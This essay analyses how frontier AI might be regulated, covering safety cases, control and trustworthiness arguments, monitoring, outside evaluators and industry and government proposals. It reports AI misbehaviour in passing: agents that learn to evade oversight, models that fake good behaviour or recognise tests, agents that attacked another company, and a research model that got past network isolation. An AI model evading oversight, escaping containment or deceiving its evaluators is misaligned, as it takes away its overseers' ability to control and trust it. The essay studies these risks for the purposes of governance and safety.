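The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the Act's definitions of systems and models broad enough to cover them, but calls its views on agents "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues agree that agents are covered, but question whether a provider can show that an agent meets the requirements.

They recommend that the provider begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is good advice for an agent that processes invoices, but the inventory could never be complete for an agent that can run any code and visit any website, just as the maintenance agent had no complete list of hazards.

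The study's survey of common agents also shows that the high-risk category depends little on what an agent can do. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk because recruitment is in Annex III. A programming agent that writes code, changes a company's cloud systems and releases software generally isn't, although other laws may apply to it. It could do much more damage than the screening agent if it malfunctioned, but Annex III is based on sensitive uses.

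Human oversight is another difficulty. Nannini and colleagues warn that an agent trained through rewards may learn to evade oversight, for example if it scores better when nobody interrupts it. They recommend using controls outside the model to limit an agent's access, much as the taxiing system does. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The standards may not solve these problems soon. The study quotes a report by the Future Society, a policy organisation, predicting that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

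Even this study does not cover superintelligence. It excludes systems that could change their own goals or area of use without outside control, calling them "the domain of science fiction". That limit is sensible for a guide to complying with current law, but it leaves out the behaviour that worries people most about superintelligence.

### Robots with more than one job

General-purpose robots create similar problems in the physical world. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed policies in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom and found that rules for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles were insufficient for robots with broader abilities. Existing rules poorly suit highly autonomous machines that keep learning. The paper recommends mandatory testing and certification.

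One of their examples is a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't understand that the glass will slide off and break. An engineer could use IEC 61508 to show that the robot's traditional safety functions work, such as stopping when it touches a person or never moving its arm faster than a set speed. The robot could obey both limits and still cause this accident or hand someone the wrong medicine.

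Perlo and colleagues also complained that the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules overlapped confusingly. The 2026 amendment dealt with much of this overlap by moving AI in machinery to the machinery rules, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements that apply by August 2028. The change makes it clearer which law a robot maker must follow, but it doesn't set out how an assessor should test a household robot that cooks, cleans and looks after a sick relative.

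### The case for regulating the process

Defenders of these instruments can reply that no one yet knows what score on which test would make a general model safe enough. A product standard would therefore have to set an arbitrary threshold, and developers might train their models to pass it. A law can still require a company to look for dangerous capabilities, make someone responsible for managing them, and report what goes wrong. These duties also produce the records and incident reports that a future product standard would need.

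Safety-critical industries have long used this approach, and DG CNECT's report finds that the code's rules on responsibility reflect their best practices. Aviation relies on a disciplined process for Level A software. If an auditor finds that a company skipped its own safety tests, that finding is important even if the auditor doesn't know how the model would have performed.

The comparison with aviation supports process duties, but meeting those duties doesn't certify that the product is safe. The process for Level A software applies to a particular function, and every step produces evidence about whether the code performs it. The regulator also decides whether that evidence is good enough before the aircraft carries passengers. Under the code of practice, a company sets its own limits for acceptable risk and decides for itself whether to release the model. Commercial pressure can affect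 both choices, even in a company that follows every procedure honestly.

Process duties are therefore a reasonable way to regulate general models while product criteria are missing. They could also become part of a stronger approval system, because companies' reports to the AI Office already contain some of the evidence an applicant would submit. But the Act doesn't require the office to accept that evidence before a model is released.

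## The case for approving frontier models on a safety case

Some researchers would require a developer to persuade a reviewer, before training or releasing a frontier model, that the model is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. The EU AI Act doesn't include this step. The developer would make the argument in a safety case, and the reviewer would try to refute it. This is the leading technical proposal for systems that existing standards can't handle, and OpenAI and Anthropic already write documents that resemble safety cases.

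### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case spells out the argument that links the evidence to a claim about safety. In Rushby's example, the main claim might be that a fire in an airliner's cargo hold won't bring down the aircraft. The developer could argue that automatic equipment will detect the fire and put it out before it spreads, and offer test fires and the detectors' reliability records as evidence.

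The reviewer looks for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim could be false even if the evidence for it is true. For example, the fire might burn through the detector's wiring before the detector reacts. The developer must show that this can't happen, change the design, or admit that some risk remains. The reviewer should also ask what new dangers the fire equipment creates, such as extinguishing gas leaking into the cabin.

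A large case can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw it as a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such diagram notation.

According to Rushby, safety cases and standards have opposite strengths. A standard contains an industry's accumulated experience and sets a dependable minimum, but it changes slowly and may miss a danger specific to one system. The omission may also go unnoticed, because a standard mostly leaves unstated why following it would make a system safe. A safety case can be tailored to an unusual system, but it depends much more on its writers' reasoning.

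### From nuclear plants to driverless cars

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A public inquiry recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation, and regulations required this from 1992. Railway operators had a similar duty from 1994, as the government prepared to privatise the national railway. In each industry, the regulator set the goal and left the operator to work out how to meet it at a particular site.

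UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, applies the method to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The manufacturer must write a safety case that addresses the many hazards and common mistakes listed in the standard, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate. The manufacturer must also keep collecting data that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For instance, if the case assumes that the car can detect pedestrians in heavy rain, the manufacturer has to track how often it fails to.

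UL 4600 shows that engineers can write a safety case for a product that relies on neural networks, even if the product's written requirements are incomplete. But a driverless car performs one task, and its maker can specify where it will drive. The developer of a frontier model must first decide which hazards the safety case should cover. Feakins and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which hazards to include or who should choose them.

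### The main arguments for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out how a developer might do this for catastrophes, such as those that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. The developer would work through six steps:

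1. Describe everything it wants to deploy, including all copies of the model, the software around them and the people who review their outputs.
2. List the outcomes that must not happen.
3. Justify its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights.
4. Divide the whole into smaller parts, such as one agent and the program that monitors it.
5. Argue that no part is likely to cause a listed outcome alone.
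6. Argue that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

The approval would last for a fixed period, and the reviewer could revoke it if new evidence undermined the case. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe during that period should be below 0.1 per cent.

The fifth step takes most of the work, and they describe several kinds of argument for it. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause the outcome in any realistic setting, even if someone published its weights and removed every safeguard. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might be able to cause harm but claims that the safeguards around it prevent this. The taxiing aircraft's monitor is a safeguard of this kind. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause great harm but claims that it reliably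 won't.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since written outlines of an inability argument for cyberattacks and of a control argument, according to Feakins and colleagues, who criticise the cyberattack outline for supporting one claim directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two. A model's failure on a set of hacking tests doesn't by itself show that it poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Someone has to explain why a model that fails those tests would also fail at real attacks.

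### One hazard, before and after the model has the ability

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chat model to the public for six months. For one hazard, the developer claims the model won't give anyone substantial help in making a biological weapon.

The developer begins with an inability argument. Experts list the ways a model could help and design harmless stand-in tasks, because testing the real tasks would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of questions related to weapon development, where a score above 50 per cent would be a warning. Suppose the model scores 30 per cent. In case it has knowledge that ordinary questions don't bring out, the developer then trains a copy on correct answers written by experts, and the copy scores 35 per cent.

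The reviewer now looks for defeaters. The stand-in questions may not cover the kind of help that matters most. The extra training may have failed to bring out an ability the model has, and Clymer and colleagues admit that researchers don't have a good understanding of when such training works. Users may connect the model to new software that makes it more capable. The developer can answer some of these doubts by showing that the model fails even on much easier versions of the tasks, which leaves a margin of safety.

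A year later, the developer's next model scores 70 per cent. This doesn't prove that the model could help someone make a weapon, because answering questions is different from succeeding in a laboratory. But the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. The main claim stays the same, and nearly everything beneath it has to change:

| Part of the case | First model | Second model |
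|---|---|---|
| Central argument | It can't give substantial help | Safeguards prevent it from giving that help |
| Main evidence | Low scores on stand-in tasks, even after extra training | Skilled testers' failure to defeat the safeguards, and records that the safeguards are running |
| Effect if someone steals the weights | Little, if the margin is large | The argument fails, because the thief can run the model without the safeguards |
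| Release of the weights to the public | Possible | Not possible under this argument |
| What to watch after approval | New tools or training that add the ability | Faults in the safeguards, attempts at misuse and the security of the weights |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes a similar change of argument in the company's policy on severe risks. In one report, OpenAI assesses whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and in a second it assesses the safeguards.

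Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, and retrospectively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer who had only examined how well the classifiers worked in tests would have missed the gap.

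The developer could also argue that the second model can be trusted to refuse dangerous requests. This is hard to show for a public product, because millions of users will try far more approaches than the testers did. Refusals are therefore more useful as one safeguard among several.

Feakins and colleagues would start the safety case much earlier, with the choice of training data. The developer could leave out some dangerous material, but the collection would be too large for it to find everything. The developer would then record what further training and safeguards it added, what risk remained and who accepted that risk.

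### Why the inability argument expires first

Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially very convincing, but weak for highly capable systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities too, such as earning enough money online to pay for more copies of itself. Useful and dangerous skills often overlap, since a model that can plan experiments for a vaccine researcher has much of the knowledge a weapon maker would want.

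An inability argument weakens as models improve. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests. Anthropic's claim therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. In August the company still rated this risk as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to the commentary on that month's report.

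A control argument can hold for longer because it can be valid even if the model is dangerous. But testers have to find any way around the safeguards that the model might find, and Clymer and colleagues require them to be roughly as good at this as the model is. If the model is much more capable than any person, a human team's failure to defeat the safeguards is weak evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using teams of the company's strongest models to attack its own containment. This is a sensible improvement, but it works only if the attacking models are about as capable as the contained model and are trying their hardest, and the reviewer would need evidence of both.

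### What is left for a superintelligent system

For a superintelligence, the developer would mostly have to argue that the system can be trusted. Ordinary good behaviour wouldn't be enough evidence, because the system might be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. According to Clymer and colleagues, the developer could show that the system isn't faking good behaviour, or could find out from its internal workings whether it "knows" that its actions are harmful. In 2024 they expected both approaches to need fundamental research advances.

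Their last kind of argument is deference, in which the reviewer relies on the judgement of AI advisers, much as regulators rely on human experts today. The developer still has to make a successful trustworthiness argument about the advisers, which are themselves advanced AI, so deference helps only if they are easier to check than the system they judge. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments, covering all the kinds, on practicality, strength and use with very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

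A reviewer might therefore find that nobody can make an adequate case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that it may be useful in itself to learn that we cannot understand a highly advanced AI. In an approval regime, that lack of understanding would be a reason to refuse approval.

OpenAI's leaders have accepted part of this reasoning. On 30 November 2026 they proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The first limit would depend on whether the developer can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. They also warned that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.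 If they are right, showing that a system is well-intentioned would not be enough to prove it safe.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each level of capability brings new complexities. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover neither use by staff nor release to the public. The guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, since they may then behave differently.

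By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before external release. During research, when the company is less sure of a model's behaviour, it relies heavily on containment and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, its own good behaviour and the controls on each system matter more. The safety case is therefore close to a control argument at first and includes more of a trustworthiness argument later.

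Two incidents show why it needs both. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* recounts. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on containment alone. On 20 September a research model got past the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that a central control can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. A safety case written before 20 September might well have included a claim that the research network was sealed.

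OpenAI has also let outside assessors test some of its claims. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, will examine over four months. Apollo will ask whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it while staff were using them, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors can't detect that reasoning, the absence of known attempts is much weaker evidence that models haven't made any.

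Anthropic publishes "risk reports" instead. When it wrote a pilot version, it explained that it chose the name because it wasn't arguing that it had reached a predetermined level of risk. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) still has much of the structure of a safety case. The chapter on sabotage by a model presents numbered claims, first about what to expect given earlier models and the training, then about tests of the model's behaviour. By August the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Ratings like these show which way the risk is moving, but a reviewer would also need to know the limit it must not pass.

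METR read an unredacted version of an earlier Anthropic report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers such outside reviews, but Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust that can request one hadn't done so for the August report.

None of this yet helps a company that builds a product on someone else's model. The maker of the taxiing system could include a safety case for the system's general model in its own safety case, but Barrett and colleagues found that frontier developers don't make such cases available to customers.

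### The Nimrod and the danger of proving what you already believe

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork and misjudged the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. According to Rushby, the review found the safety case worthless.

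The Nimrod case is an extreme example of confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a reviewer who reads only their argument may not notice what is missing. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if it has a launch date to meet and its earlier model behaved well.

Clymer and colleagues propose that an independent team write an opposing "risk case", so that the reviewer hears both sides as in a trial. They want regulators to fund this team enough for it to put in at least as much expert effort as the developer. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. But that is a weak argument against this proposal, which would give the reviewer a risk case in addition to the safety case.

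Feakins and colleagues' more serious objection is that AI developers too often test a finished model, find nothing wrong and conclude that it is safe. Aircraft engines are safe mainly because of decisions made throughout their design, and the tests only confirm this. A proper safety case begins before development and continues until the system is retired. OpenAI's decision to start with training partly meets this objection, although its September guidelines apply only to the reinforcement learning stage.

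### How confident is confident enough?

Most safety arguments for AI are in words, which makes it hard to tell how much doubt remains. Clymer and colleagues allow developers to give each claim a probability and combine them. Suppose the case against the biological hazard needs five independent claims to be true, and experts are 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that all five are true is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 per cent.

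Each claim sounded nearly certain, yet there is almost a one in four chance that at least one is false. To bring that chance down to 0.1 per cent, the experts could have only about 0.02 per cent doubt about each claim, and nobody can judge the quality of a set of test questions that precisely.

Defenders can fairly reply that a false claim doesn't always lead to a catastrophe. If one safeguard is weaker than the developer thought, another may still work, and most users don't want to build a weapon. Reviewers can also use rough numbers to see which claim most needs better evidence. But a shared mistake could undermine several claims at once, as it could with the taxiing model and its monitor.

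British safety law instead requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for frontier AI, but recognise that the severity of a catastrophe that ended humanity would seem infinite. This is a problem for their suggestion because no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. Someone would still have to set a maximum acceptable probability, and people could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of a thousand.

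Even a good method depends on the people who use it. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that the company rushed from one launch to the next and left too little room for care. The News reports that he blamed its culture more than any missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI's guidelines would let each of several senior managers veto a training run after reading the safety case, and would count safety in the performance reviews of those who run the training. These incentives are useful, but the managers would all still work for the company that wants to finish the model.

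## Who would grant approval, an agency or a standards body

A safety case needs a reviewer with the power to reject it. In 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each proposed a way to provide one, and the Trump administration set up voluntary schemes of its own. The proposals identify largely the same dangers as important, but differ on who may stop a model and what should happen when the evidence is merely inadequate.

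### Anthropic's power to block

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules modelled on the FAA's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He proposes that a qualified third party test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release.

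Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarises Amodei's proposal as a federal agency that could block releases from the first day. The proposal itself is milder, as Amodei would accept testing by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published with the essay, gives a fuller version. It offers several ways to "block or deter" unsafe models and suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter one.

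The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. In one version, a government agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
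2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards running.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more models until it corrects the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to guard against abuse, the agency might have to go to court for these remedies and might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk.

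The four grounds omit a common result, in which an evaluator may find that a developer hasn't shown its model to be safe, without finding that the model is dangerous. In May 2026, for example, METR judged that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of the staff survey behind it. An aircraft maker whose evidence is inadequate gets no certificate, but under this version of the framework an AI developer could apparently still release its model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants certification to come before release.

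The framework's "annual certification" is the developer's own statement that it has followed its safety framework, so in ISO/IEC's terms it is a declaration.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Industry would probably pay most of the costs, because the body would need highly paid staff and a great deal of computing power.

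The body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

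That last step would bring Hassabis's scheme closer to certification than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's is named after the FAA. A model without a pass could not enter the American market, so missing evidence would count against its developer. But Hassabis doesn't say what would count as a pass, or who would decide that the tests had proved effective. He also wants the body to update its tests about every three months and eventually to write its own secret ones, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. This would make a pass harder to fake, but two models that passed six months apart might have met different requirements.

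FINRA is an imperfect model for this job. It polices the firms and people who sell shares but does not certify that any share is a safe investment. It also has power because the law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. A voluntary AI body would have no such power over a developer that withdrew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped the body would be working within months, ideally before the end of the year.

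### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI issued a blueprint for federal rules eight days before Anthropic published its framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's evaluator cannot block a deployment, and policymakers would still have to create the thresholds and assessor institutions the scheme depends on.

By September OpenAI wanted binding rules and a discussion of when to stop. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes for the company that Congress should pass mandatory safety requirements based on a model's capabilities. Until then, OpenAI would work with other developers on voluntary standards, starting with how to monitor models for misbehaviour. It also endorsed two California bills about assessors. SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations,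 and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.

The company's proposal of 30 November, that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing successive capability thresholds, needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, and calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

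(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose the model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8 × 4)^(1/4) = 4, the same as if it had guessed each time among four equally likely words. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

Perplexity has the advantage of improving smoothly, whereas a model can reach the top score on an ordinary test, which then can't measure further progress. But a perplexity score depends on the text chosen and on how the model divides text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. It also leaves out much of what makes an agent dangerous, such as its tools and the later training that teaches it to pursue long tasks. And a perplexity threshold only determines when a developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI accepts that applying such standards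 will take judgement, but it doesn't say who would make those judgements.

### The June order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

In an order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump asked companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals.

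Under the order, a developer first asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that the decision depends on a classified benchmarking process for hacking ability, which several agencies had 60 days to develop. Publishing the test could help attackers and would let developers train for it, but secrecy makes unfair decisions hard to detect. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an opaque procedure could let an administration block a model for political reasons on the pretext of security.

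The same month, Anthropic withdrew access to its Claude Fable 5 model after the government intervened. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* describes the government's action against the company's models in terms of a product recall. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, objected that the government's action amounted to licensing without known requirements.

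His criticism is sound whether or not the model was dangerous. The order disclaims any licensing power, but a company that has to withdraw a product when officials object effectively needs their permission to sell it. An applicant for an aircraft certificate knows the regulations in advance, can propose a means of compliance, and can see which requirement it failed, while a developer in Anthropic's position can only guess what would satisfy the government next time. Officials could fairly reply that they can't leave a dangerous model in use while they write criteria. That justifies an emergency power, but it is also a reason to write the criteria before the next emergency.

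The administration argues against fixed rules mainly on grounds of speed and competition. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, called unnecessary regulation the biggest threat to American innovation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the president's AI task force. He expects oversight to develop through dialogue and points to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force has 120 days to report on both standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation.

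### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

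The text had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

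Each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards in place, which is an awkward order. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An auditor could therefore confirm that a monitoring program runs as designed without deciding whether the monitored model is safe enough to release, a limit shared by ISO/IEC 42001 audits.

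The accord may still achieve something, because it commits rival companies to let outsiders check their controls within about three months of signing. Congress could hardly have acted that quickly, and the accord's text allows for the measures to become law later.

| Scheme | Who decides | What gets tested | What happens on failure | What is undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | An agency, relying on independent evaluators | Four catastrophic risks | Fines or limits on deployment, perhaps through a court | How much risk is "significant" |
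| Hassabis's standards body | The body, under federal oversight | Dangerous abilities and signs of deception | At first nothing binding; later, no release in the US | The pass mark, and when passing becomes mandatory |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Nobody named | Capability, then safeguards | The developer should not go beyond the threshold | The thresholds and what safeguards suffice |
| June 2026 order | Federal agencies decide which models are covered | Hacking ability | No licensing power | The benchmark, to anyone without clearance |
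| White House Accord | Each company, with an auditor it hires | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The company fixes the problem | Test methods and when audits must finish |

### Whether the FAA comparison holds

An aircraft regulator knows from mature engineering how metal fatigues and how often pumps fail, so it can tell a weak safety argument from a strong one. An AI regulator would have to judge the risk of losing control of a model, and there is no accepted way to measure that risk.

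In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents independently of the FAA and publishes its findings, so every manufacturer can learn from one company's mistake. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical safety incidents to an agency within 15 days, but it would exempt those reports from public records laws and proposes no independent investigator.

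An aircraft type also has a fixed design, and it does little harm to the public before it enters service. A developer can give a model new tools after a review, and the model may cause damage before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, and one of its research models got past network isolation in September. A regulator that could only block public releases would have been too late in both cases. Anthropic's framework partly addresses this by including internal use in the risk reports.

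Supporters of the comparison can point out that aviation regulation began before the engineering was mature. The United States issued its first aircraft type certificate in 1927, when flying was still very dangerous, and the rules improved along with the aircraft. This is a good reason to start an AI regulator early. But a crash in the 1920s killed only a handful of people, so regulators could let flying continue while they learned from the crashes. Amodei himself says that his comparison suits the present stage of AI, and that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that could be made into weapons.

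Even in a mature field, review can fail when too much of it depends on the applicant. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the company could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

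During development Boeing also made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to act on its behalf, and they did much of the certification work. A US House committee investigated and in 2020 criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which about four in ten of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

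Rushby defended delegation on the grounds that insiders understand a system best. The 737 MAX shows that their knowledge is not enough if it doesn't reach the people deciding on approval. The FAA had binding rules, legal power and decades of experience, but it still approved a dangerous design because it relied on Boeing's classification of the hazard. A reviewer of AI systems would depend on the developer even more. It would need to examine the developer's assumptions itself and be told of every significant change made since its last review.

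### What an outside evaluator may see and say

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent test of how much an outsider can learn. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined data on the company's training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, but was very uncertain about this estimate.

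Direct access let METR discount weak evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration, which someone who had read only that report could not have discovered.

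Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion either. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

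That is a serious reason for secrecy, and aircraft makers also keep design data from the public. But the FAA can see the confidential data and refuse the certificate. METR saw the evidence but had no power to act on it, while the legislators and officials who might act had only the redacted version. Secrecy from the public would matter less if the deciding body could see everything.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Under that policy, however, Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed a threshold.

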